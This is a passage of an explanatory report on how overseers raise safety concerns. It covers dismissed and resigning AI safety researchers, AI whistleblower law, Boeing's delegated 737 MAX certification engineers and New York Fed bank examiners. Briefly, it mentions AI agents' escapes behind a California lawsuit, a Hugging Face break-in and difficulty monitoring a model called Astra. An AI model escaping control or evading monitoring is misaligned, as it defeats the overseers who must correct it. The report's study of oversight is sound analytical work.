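| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Its leader, Miles Brundage, had resigned |
| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" |

The dates do not show retaliation. A team may close because its leader has left, and a reorganization can move safety work closer to the people who build products. But every closure removes colleagues who might have backed an objection, and Asch's experiments suggest that having even one ally can matter a lot.

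### A resignation that current employees endorsed

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 7 September 2026. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were locked in a race because they trusted no rival to be as responsible.

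Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two of the researcher's senior colleagues publicly supported parts of the warning without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's work on alignment science, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who led its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were, the more they worried.

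In 2024, employees still at OpenAI asked anonymously for the right to warn. Two years later, these team leaders at another company said under their own names that the technology might kill everyone. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development.

But Hubinger and Marks were giving opinions about the whole industry, and did not reveal a test result or accuse a named manager of burying one. An executive can tolerate, and may even share, the view that AI is dangerous and still object strongly when an employee tells outsiders that next week's product failed a test. Their posts are good evidence that Anthropic tolerated gloomy opinions, but weak evidence of how it would treat someone who disclosed a specific finding.

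Coxon no longer had to work with anyone he criticized. Resigning frees an insider to speak, but it also ends their access, so they cannot check whether the company fixes the problem.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the newspaper described an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

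Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had also let METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, examine internal records of the incident with another research group. Korbak was METR's technical contact, and he had publicly expressed concern about monitoring Astra a month earlier.

OpenAI first said that an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information and had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, CBS News, 2026). It later told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also said in a public statement that the dismissals "were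 not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026).

The researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page letter and separate posts on social media. Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ from one another:

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
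| Korbak | Technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Hugging Face investigation; keeping AI models open to monitoring | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal |

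Korbak said he received his reason only verbally and without details. The letter also said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. All three denied telling the news site The Information about problems with monitoring Astra (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

They sent the letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council, which are meant to check OpenAI's safety decisions. By then, the people raising the dispute had lost their jobs. The letter asked OpenAI to keep its models open to monitoring, continue admitting outside evaluators and let its own researchers talk to outside researchers. In an internal memo, a research leader at OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and wrote that the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

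OpenAI has not publicly said what the information was, which rule each person broke or what harm followed. METR declined to comment to NPR. Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, complained about this lack of detail. According to iFeng, he did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret they liked, but he wrote that the kind of information mattered a great deal in judging such a serious step.

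Both sides could be partly right, since the researchers may have broken a real rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in people it found less troublesome. An investigator could test this by checking whether OpenAI also dismissed colleagues who shared similar material or kept old access to an inbox. A dated request to the IT department would support part of Wang's account, though it would not show whether she opened the inbox after she stopped needing it.

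If Korbak's description is correct, OpenAI withheld written details from the people it dismissed. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel matters out of the press, but those reasons do not explain withholding the details from the dismissed people themselves.

METR had published its report in late August, so the dismissals could not have suppressed that finding, but they could affect the next one. A researcher who has seen a colleague lose their job after dealing with evaluators may answer the evaluators' questions more narrowly, even if OpenAI had a good reason for the dismissal, because nobody outside knows what it was.

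### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October, two days after the news of the dismissals, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson explaining why he had left OpenAI. iFeng reported that he had led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework and the safety reports for 12 launches. He had worked there for three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

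Robinson wrote that OpenAI's approach of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as AI became more capable. He praised his former colleagues' efforts but thought the company rushed between launches and left too little room for care. He proposed that AI companies learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and several layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

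OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) found no reported connection between the safety employee's resignation and the three dismissals.

Robinson's criticism is credible because he helped write the rules and still thought they were not the main problem. A framework that requires a test before every launch does not give the testers another month if everyone around them treats the launch date as fixed.

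His essay described a general way of working, and like Coxon, he published it when he no longer needed his colleagues' cooperation. Some online commenters demanded that people who resign on principle disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. This would be useful to know but hard to interpret, because wealth may mean that someone gave up little by resigning, or it may be what made it possible for an honest person to leave.

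### What the law protects

The AI cases depend on what protects an overseer who takes a finding to an outside safety group such as METR. Most whistleblower laws cover this situation poorly.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules cover employees of the most advanced AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. As enacted, they leave out most other employees, as well as contractors. (An older California law protects employees more generally if they report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or a superior.)

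The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee may report the problem to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send updates to anyone who uses it.

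METR is not one of these recipients, so SB 53 would not protect an overseer who sent METR a finding without permission, and would not cancel a confidentiality agreement that forbade sending it.

An overseer who had first told a superior would have a better case. If the overseer shows that this internal report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the overseer anyway for legitimate reasons. That is a demanding standard, but the developer might meet it by pointing to an unauthorised disclosure to METR, even if the internal report was its real motive.

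In the European Union, people can report suspected breaches of the AI Act by developers of general-purpose AI through a confidential channel at the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the act. The directive covers contractors, shareholders and former workers as well as employees. Once a whistleblower shows that they reported a breach and suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason.

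The directive lets people go straight to an authority. It protects public disclosure in fewer circumstances, such as when an earlier report produced no proper response or the danger to the public is imminent. A private message to METR fits neither route well. The protection also works through the national laws of EU countries, so a researcher employed in San Francisco could report to the AI Office but might have to rely on anonymity to keep their job.

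The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors across the United States who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The protection would apply even if no AI law forbids the conduct they report. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the present Congress ends in January 2027.

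| Law | Whom it covers | Who may receive the report | Unauthorised report to METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees with safety duties at frontier developers | State attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, colleagues who can correct the problem | Not protected |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors and others with a work connection | The employer and public authorities; the public in limited cases | Probably not protected |
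| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors | Not protected |

An overseer who wants legal protection should therefore take a finding to a public authority. The authority may be a poor substitute for METR if it lacks staff who can understand the finding, since part of METR's value is that it can tell a serious result from a harmless one. Legislators could address this by letting a regulator approve expert groups to receive reports under a duty of confidentiality.

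None of these laws would have helped much with Korbak's dispute as he describes it. OpenAI had authorised him to talk to METR, so the disagreement was about what he was allowed to tell it, which whistleblower laws are poorly suited to settle.

### How an outside route changes bargaining inside

An outside reporting route can affect a decision even if nobody uses it. Suppose the delay from fixing a fault would cost a company $10 million, and an outside report of the unfixed fault would cost it $50 million. Managers who care only about cost should fix the fault if they think the chance of such a report is above one in five. An overseer who could plausibly make the report therefore has bargaining power, even if they never mention reporting.

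An overseer's threat to report outside the chain of command works only if managers believe it. They will doubt it if the overseer would lose a career and a fortune by carrying it out, so protection from retaliation can change decisions even when nobody goes to court. If the protection works well, outside reports may fall because managers settle more disputes internally.

Public authorities also depend on insiders to know what to ask for. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over its agents' escapes, and the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If that is true, an investigator without inside help could spend months requesting documents and still miss the important one.

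In its reply to the dismissed researchers, OpenAI argued that its work depends on "a high degree of trust", ABC News reported. This is the best argument against outside reporting, and it rests on more than self-interest. Engineers tell an overseer about half-finished work because they expect discretion. If they start to fear that a remark will reach a newspaper, they will say less in front of the overseer and write less down. Carmen Segarra, a bank examiner who secretly recorded meetings at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gave the public rare evidence of such conversations, but colleagues who expect to be recorded will speak differently. Leaks can also expose security weaknesses or reveal methods to competitors.

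The company can respond to one overseer's disclosure by restricting access, which leaves the next overseer less informed. An outside route raises p, the chance of discovery in the earlier formula, but only for problems that insiders can still see.

Silence also has drawbacks. Boeing's own staff surveys found that engineers feared speaking up, which suggests that keeping concerns inside a company does not ensure that people there talk candidly. Trust that depends on an overseer never reporting anything serious also does little for the public, even if it makes the office more pleasant.

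The objection is much stronger for some recipients than others. A regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality can investigate a dangerous result without showing it to competitors, but a newspaper generally cannot. This supports protecting reports to authorities and approved experts, and protecting reports to the press only when those earlier reports have failed or there is no time to make them. The EU directive takes roughly this approach.

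When a company invites in outside evaluators, the two sides can settle most of the difficulty beforehand by agreeing in writing on what the evaluators may see, naming someone to rule quickly on documents that may be off limits, and requiring the company to put any alleged breach in writing. If OpenAI had such an agreement covering Korbak's work with METR, comparing it with his messages would show whether he had exceeded it.

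## Boeing engineers who certify aircraft for the regulator

In American aviation, some company engineers make decisions on behalf of the government regulator, while the company pays and manages them. Boeing had about 1,500 of these engineers when it developed the 737 MAX. Two of the new airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators then collected years of internal emails and test records, which show what some of the engineers knew and whom they told.

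### From individual designees to a company unit

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Its staff is too small to check every part, and the people who know a new flight computer best usually work for its maker. For more than 50 years, the FAA has therefore let qualified people in industry confirm on its behalf that designs meet its rules.

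Until the 2000s, the FAA relied mainly on individual designees. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), each designee had an adviser at the FAA with similar expertise, who answered questions and monitored the work. Appointments usually lasted a year, and designees had no right to renewal. Many designees were company employees, so the conflict of interest is not new, but they knew the FAA could end their appointments.

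In 2005 the FAA adopted rules for Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a new system in which it authorises a company to set up an internal unit whose members approve designs. Boeing chose and managed the members of its unit. Most members dealt with the FAA's specialists through Boeing's managers and senior advisers, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists received. The FAA concentrated on whether the unit as a whole had sound procedures.

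The FAA argued that this would free its own engineers for work that mattered more to safety, and that the unit would be independent of the rest of the company. The union representing FAA engineers objected that oversight would become less specific and less technical.

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes a former Boeing engineer who worked under both the old and new systems. He said that individual designees under the old system knew "we'd lose our livelihood" if they did not decide as the FAA would. The report also includes evidence that the FAA could be slow to remove a designee. In one case, it became concerned about a designee's work in 1997 but did not end the appointment until January 2001.

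Unit members often had a second job as technical experts on the same aircraft. The problem also existed outside Boeing. Richard Kucera, a former engineer at the engine maker GE Aviation, told Senate staff that he had to both prepare engines for tests and conduct those tests for the FAA.

### A question about one sensor

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. In both crashes, a false reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

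In December 2015, fifteen months before the FAA certified the aircraft, a Boeing unit member asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" (AOA stands for angle of attack) or whether something checked the reading. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found that colleagues largely dismissed the question. It came up again the following June:

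1. On 13 June 2016 a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to adjust the aircraft. The same unit member studied the data and recommended putting the problem through Boeing's formal tracking process.
2. On 15 June another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. In both crashes it kept running.
3. On 20 June an engineer who had raised similar concerns received the reply "I don't think it is safety". The writer did add that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the aircraft badly out of balance.
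4. On 22 June a review meeting agreed on an "easy fix" to the point at which MCAS switched on. It found "no real requirement violation", and decided that sensor failures did not call for a redesign and that the changes needed no further flight tests.

The matter stopped at that meeting. Nobody passed the unit member's concerns to the FAA, and no rule required anyone to.

The unit member had asked a question and had not refused to approve anything, so no manager overruled a refusal. The meeting narrowed the concern to the nuisance the pilot had noticed and set aside the possibility of a faulty sensor. The unit member may have found the answers convincing. Boeing told the committee that a group of technical experts and pilots had judged that crews could handle repeated activation with well-understood techniques.

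Boeing's explanation deserves some weight. Engineers on a large project ask thousands of questions, colleagues answer most of them correctly, and these emails stand out only because of what happened later. The Democratic staff who wrote the House report also chose which emails to quote. But everyone who answered the unit member worked for Boeing, whose design was in question, and one of them was wrong about a fact that the FAA's specialists could have asked the company to demonstrate.

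### The pilot who took ten seconds

Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. In a simulator test in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic", the FAA's term for failures likely to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

An engineer asked two test pilots that November whether Boeing should use the more serious rating, since some pilots might not react quickly enough. Boeing kept the lower rating, "hazardous". The choice mattered because, under FAA guidance, the failure of one component should never be able to cause a catastrophe. With the higher rating, Boeing would have struggled to justify using a single sensor.

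Six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 repeated the ten-second result. At least four unit members prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies of them. The committee found no sign that any of the four told the FAA. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer for the 737 MAX, said he learned of the result only while preparing for his interview with committee staff in 2020.

The unit members' silence is harder to excuse than the outcome of the June meeting, because the result was in writing and several people who were supposed to represent the FAA had seen it. Even so, they may not have broken any rule. In a draft review of MCAS after the first crash, the FAA identified gaps in what Boeing had told it but no failure to comply with regulations. A unit member who thinks the job is to check a design against the rules can do it conscientiously without telling the regulator about a danger the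 rules do not mention.

The FAA also relied on the unit more each year. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

### What Boeing's engineers said in surveys

Boeing and the FAA have repeatedly asked these engineers about pressure from managers. The 2016 results come from a document that a whistleblower gave the House committee, and the 2021 results come from the Senate report. The other two sets come from Gates's *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary*.

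| Date | Who asked | Who answered | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Boeing | More than 520 unit members | 39% perceived undue pressure; 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it |
| 2019 | Boeing | Unit members, number unknown | 44% reported undue pressure; 37% feared retaliation |
| May to July 2021 | The FAA | 32 Boeing staff, in interviews | 35% raised concerns about independence |
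| Spring 2022 | Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, for Boeing | 71% of just over 1,000 engineers | Just under 14% perceived interference; 24% feared retaliation |

Each survey asked a different group a different question, so the results (39, 44, 35 and 14) cannot show that the problem grew and then shrank. An engineer might count a tense conversation about a deadline as "undue pressure" but not as "interference". Engineers may also answer the regulator differently than they answer their employer.

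The FAA's figure of 35% is especially uncertain because it represents about 11 of only 32 people. If the FAA had picked those 32 at random, the true share in the whole unit could plausibly have been anywhere from 20% to 52%. Their comments are more useful than the percentage. One engineer described resisting pressure when called into meetings where an expert from the aircraft programme explained why the engineer's position was flawed, and where the engineer was told to approve the item without involving the FAA. "This is something I have to stand up to often," the engineer said.

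In the 2022 survey, 49% of engineers who answered a direct question about changes in interference said it had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it was worse. The 45% are hard to interpret because they could include engineers who had never faced interference as well as those who faced as much as before.

Soltes said that people who cited interference mostly gave examples from the past, and that about 20% of employees at any large multinational say they fear retaliation. Mike Dostert, a recently retired FAA engineer, called Boeing's 24% "a terrible result". Dostert has the better argument, because an ordinary company is a low standard for people who stand in for a safety regulator. Roughly 100 of these engineers perceived interference and 170 feared retaliation. Some of the 29% who did not reply may have stayed silent out of the same fear.

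The 2016 survey is the most telling of the four because Boeing had the results four months before the FAA certified the 737 MAX. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the 737 MAX programme, told committee staff that they knew of the survey but did not regard undue pressure as a significant issue. When the committee asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the 39%, he replied that 97% of employees in the survey understood the process for reporting pressure. But 29% of the engineers had said they were worried about using that process.

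### Shopping for a signature

If several unit members have the authority to approve a design, a manager who is refused by one can take the same drawing to another. This practice, called approver shopping, is a form of bypass. The manager neither overrules the first engineer nor threatens anyone, and the file ends up with a valid approval from a qualified person.

A check can be much weaker when a manager can choose who approves a report. Suppose ten unit members are qualified to approve a doubtful test report, and each has a 10% chance of accepting it. If the company must abide by the first answer, the report has a 10% chance of approval. If a manager can keep asking until someone agrees, and the engineers judge independently, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Engineers in one office tend to share standards, which would lower that figure, but a manager who knows which engineer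 is the most lenient may need to ask only once.

Approver shopping leaves little trace, so its frequency is hard to measure. FAA staff have complained of something similar at the FAA itself. In a survey of FAA safety employees that ended in early 2020, one wrote that companies keep going up the agency's chain of command "until they get the answers they want".

A second opinion is often legitimate, since the first engineer may be wrong or lack the right expertise. The company can allow second opinions and still prevent managers from shopping for approval if it records every refusal and sends it to the FAA with any later approval, so that managers can't hide it. The second engineer should write down a judgment before reading the first one's reasons, as Deutsch and Gerard's experiment suggests, and should then have to answer those reasons.

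### The 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but restored parts of the older system:

- **Appointments.** Since January 2022, a company has needed the FAA's approval for each new unit member. Gates reported that in 2021 the FAA had complained of Boeing appointing younger engineers who lacked the necessary expertise.
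- **Advisers.** The FAA must assign its own specialists to advise unit members and monitor their work. Companies may not forbid members to contact the FAA.
- **Interference.** A supervisor at a maker of airliners who interferes with a unit member's work breaks the law and can face a personal fine. Unit members must report interference to a designated office in the company, which investigates and informs the FAA.

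The law also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA how systems such as MCAS work and how they can fail. This requirement would have covered the question about the single sensor, and it makes disclosure the company's duty instead of relying on one engineer to go over colleagues' heads. Congress also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

| | Individual designee | Unit member before the law | Unit member under the law |
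|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the engineer? | The FAA | The company | The company, with the FAA's approval |
| Who pays the engineer? | The company or a client | The company | The company |
| Who can end the appointment? | The FAA | The company or the FAA | The company or the FAA |
| Who hears from the engineer? | An FAA adviser | Mainly company managers | Company managers and an FAA adviser |

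The ban on interference is narrower than it sounds. It covers "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would think was meant to influence the engineer improperly, and other duties that conflict with the engineer's work for the FAA. A manager who politely takes a drawing from one engineer to a more willing one might not break the ban. It would not have helped with the sensor question either, since the engineers who answered it seem to have believed what they said.

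The advisers could do more, because an engineer can mention a worry to an adviser without making a formal accusation. But advisers need time for those conversations. In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general counted 25 FAA engineers and technical project managers overseeing about 1,500 Boeing unit members, or 60 each. Talking with each of those 60 for an hour a month would take more than a third of an adviser's working time. In late 2021 the Senate Commerce Committee reported that the FAA had missed its legal deadline for working out how many more specialists it needed.

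### The expert panel and the years since

The law also created a panel of experts to review safety culture at Boeing and other companies with these units. The panel published its findings in February 2024, after conducting more than 250 interviews and reviewing over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It found that Boeing had reorganised its unit's management, which reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that some remained, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide whom Boeing lays off first. The panel also found a gap between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced. Some interviewees, including unit members, doubted that they could report problems without retaliation.

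The finding about pay shows that Congress left a gap in the protections for unit members. The FAA now has a say in who joins the unit, but a member who delays an aircraft still depends on Boeing for the next pay rise. Boeing could close this gap by having people outside the aircraft programmes decide members' pay and layoffs, and by letting the FAA review any decision a member disputes.

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorization for three years, starting that June. Boeing's unit had once issued the certificates that declare each finished aircraft safe to fly, but the FAA took over this job for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 the FAA gave part of the job back, with Boeing and the FAA issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare its own inspections with Boeing's, which is a better test of the unit than another survey.

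That same month the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. One allegation was that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. If the FAA is right, the pressure continued almost three years after Congress acted. Unlike with MCAS, however, an engineer recognised the fault and the regulator learned of the pressure. The FAA did not say in its announcement whether the engineer signed, which is the detail that matters most for decision stability.

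### Could the FAA do the work itself?

Manufacturers defend delegation by arguing that the FAA has neither the staff nor the expertise to replace their engineers. The scale of delegation supports their argument, since four American aircraft makers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018. To replace the 1,500 people in Boeing's unit, the FAA would need many times its present team, though fewer than 1,500 because unit members have other duties. The new staff would have to come from the same small pool that manufacturers recruit from, and they would gradually lose touch with the newest designs. Aviation regulators in other countries delegate too.

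Manufacturers can also point to the safety record. US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, while carrying billions of people. This is good evidence that the whole system was safe, but weaker evidence for delegation, because pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also kept those flights safe. The record also leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines flying an American design.

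The case for delegation is strongest for routine work. Having a government engineer recheck a familiar seat bracket would waste scarce time. The FAA intended to delegate low-risk work and stay closely involved in new or critical systems, but it delegated the review of MCAS partly because Boeing had presented it as an addition to an existing system. The 2020 law therefore limits delegation of critical features until the FAA has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. Following this rule would take the FAA much less work than replacing Boeing's whole unit.

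Government engineers would not depend on Boeing for their salaries, but their own managers could still overrule them. Michael Collins, who worked at the FAA for over 29 years, told Senate staff that a specialist had warned that the lithium-ion battery in Boeing's 787 could cause an uncontrolled fire, and wanted it enclosed in a steel box that vented outside the aircraft. By Collins's account, FAA managers overruled the specialist and left the decision to Boeing's unit, which approved the design without the box. The FAA grounded the 787 after two battery incidents in January 2013 and did not let it fly again until Boeing had added a vented metal box.

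## Bank examiners stationed inside banks

Regulators employ the examiners who work inside America's largest banks, so a bank cannot fire them or hold back their pay rises, as Boeing could with the engineers who certified its aircraft. But examiners still answer to managers at the regulator. In the best-documented dispute, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed an examiner, and a committee of her superiors rejected her finding.

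### From a finding to a formal demand

Regulators examine most American banks every 12 or 18 months. The largest banks have teams of examiners who work inside the bank all year, much as nuclear plants have resident inspectors. These examiners read internal reports, question executives and test whether the bank controls its risks. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, supervises the companies that own these banks through 12 regional Reserve Banks. The New York Fed covers several of the biggest companies, and it employs and pays its own examiners. Large banks pay fees towards the cost of supervision, but the fees do not give them control over an individual examiner's salary.

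A finding usually becomes a demand in four steps:

1. An examiner collects documents, interviews staff and writes up a problem.
2. Colleagues, managers and sometimes lawyers review the finding.
3. If they accept it, the regulator writes to the bank listing what it must fix. The finding can also lower the bank's rating.
4. If the problem is serious or persists, the regulator can seek a written commitment from the bank. It can also issue a formal order, remove senior managers or end the bank's deposit insurance, as Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) describe in *Inconsistent Regulators*.

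The examiner controls only the first step. Because supervision is confidential, outsiders seldom learn about findings that fail at the second step, and the bank itself may never hear of them.

### David Beim's report

In 2009, after the financial crisis, New York Fed president William Dudley asked David Beim to study how the bank supervised other banks. Beim was a Columbia Business School professor and had been an investment banker for 24 years. He worked with eight of the New York Fed's senior vice presidents, and later told senators that the resulting report was largely in their words and those of the witnesses they had called. Its criticism is harder to dismiss because it came partly from insiders.

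The report described examiners who were afraid of making mistakes or contradicting their superiors. Managers insisted on consensus and put findings through layers of review that weakened them, according to Common Dreams' *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a reprint of a ProPublica investigation. The report also said that examiners depended on bankers for information and often believed "a non-confrontational style" would help them get it, as quoted in Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*.

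One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) carried Beim's account that senior officers asked him to remove the remark and he refused. He said they "didn't give an argument" and "were embarrassed."

Requiring consensus can weaken a finding even if nobody is trying to protect the bank. Suppose five reviewers each have an 80% chance of leaving a finding unweakened. If they judge independently, the chance that all five do so is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A single cautious reviewer is enough to soften a warning, whereas a Boeing manager who asked several engineers for approval needed only one to say yes. Group pressure of the kind Asch studied may also discourage the examiner from defending the warning.

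Review is useful because a mistaken demand could cost a bank a lot of money. But Beim concluded in his report that supervisors found it harder to act on problems than to recognise them. Before the crisis, they noticed many of the dangers but did little about them.

### Carmen Segarra's finding on Goldman Sachs

Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed on 31 October 2011, after years of helping banks comply with regulations. She was one of the first legal and compliance specialists the Fed stationed inside large banks. Her managers told her to examine how Goldman Sachs handled conflicts of interest. Goldman had recently advised the energy company El Paso on its sale to Kinder Morgan, in which Goldman held a $4 billion stake.

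A Fed guidance letter called for large banks to have firm-wide policies on such matters. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Truthout's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra’s Finding on Goldman*, another ProPublica reprint, sets out her evidence:

- According to her minutes, a Goldman executive said that the bank had no single policy.
- After months of requests, Goldman sent hundreds of pages of documents. Only two of its six divisions had new conflict policies by December 2011, and two significant parts of another division appeared to have none at all.
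- Morgan Stanley, which the New York Fed used as Goldman's closest comparison, had a global policy with a definition of conflicts and 20 examples.

In about March 2012, Segarra presented her conclusion to the specialists who covered other large banks. Another examiner who was there recalled that nobody disagreed. This is useful support, but people in the office feared speaking up, so their silence is weaker evidence than nine written opinions would have been. A week later, she presented her conclusion to Michael Silva, the New York Fed's senior officer at Goldman, and his deputy. She said neither objected.

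On 25 April Segarra and other regulators met Goldman's executives. She and a New York state examiner had prepared 65 questions, but Silva told her at the last moment not to ask about the El Paso deal. The executives said they gave bankers no definition or examples of conflicts of interest because they wanted a central group to judge each case.

Segarra had said that Goldman had no policy "AT ALL". In mid-May Silva emailed her that such statements were "debatable at best, or alternatively, plainly incorrect". He pointed to the code of conduct on Goldman's website. The New York Fed dismissed her on 23 May, less than seven months after she started.

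The Fed's Operating Committee, a group of senior supervisors from several Reserve Banks and from Washington, also rejected her finding, but the Fed would not tell ProPublica when. Segarra said no committee member had spoken to her, and the New York Fed would not say whether the members had reviewed her evidence.

Segarra sued the New York Fed, Silva and other supervisors for wrongful dismissal. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2014, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2015. The law she relied on protects people who report possible legal or regulatory violations, and the Fed's guidance letter was not a law or regulation. The courts never decided why she lost her job or whether she was right about Goldman.

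### The Fed's account

Segarra had secretly recorded 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released excerpts in September 2014. Dudley answered questions about the recordings at a hearing that November, transcribed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Regulatory Capture* (2015). He objected that the public had heard only about ten minutes of them. He said he wanted examiners to speak up but also to follow the facts. According to Dudley, the senior supervisors had concluded that Goldman did have a policy, and Silva had encouraged Segarra to investigate whether it was any good.

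Goldman's defence was that the guidance asked for a framework for managing compliance risks across the firm, and that it had one.

The Fed's account is most convincing where it disputes the claim that Goldman had no policy at all, because the code of conduct did cover employees' personal conflicts. But the code gave no instructions for handling conflicts created by the firm's own deals, which had prompted the examination, and Goldman had not included it when Segarra asked for its policies. The narrower finding, that Goldman lacked the firm-wide policy the guidance described, looks well supported. If Silva thought Segarra had overstated her case, he could have asked her to change the wording and forwarded the rest of the finding with her evidence.

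The recordings also covered a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that Silva had called "legal but shady". He thought it was designed to make Santander's financial cushion look bigger, and said that the New York Fed's general counsel had "reined in" his response. Dudley replied that lawyers had found the deal legal, that the banks had disclosed it and that Spain's central bank had no objection. The New York Fed did make Goldman correct the impression that the Fed had approved the deal. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether anyone had warned the European regulator whose capital rules were at stake, but Dudley didn't know.

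He told Warren that he saw a supervisor less as a "cop on the beat" than as a fire warden, who makes sure that a bank can withstand trouble. This description is reasonable, but it makes it easier to set aside a finding that a bank lacks a policy, since there is no visible sign of trouble.

### Pressure from the bank and from above

In ProPublica's account, Goldman was slow to produce documents and gave incomplete answers. Silva told Segarra to drop questions and disputed her conclusion, and the New York Fed dismissed her. ProPublica does not report that Goldman asked for Silva's interventions or for her dismissal. Silva was also under pressure from above, if he was right about the general counsel.

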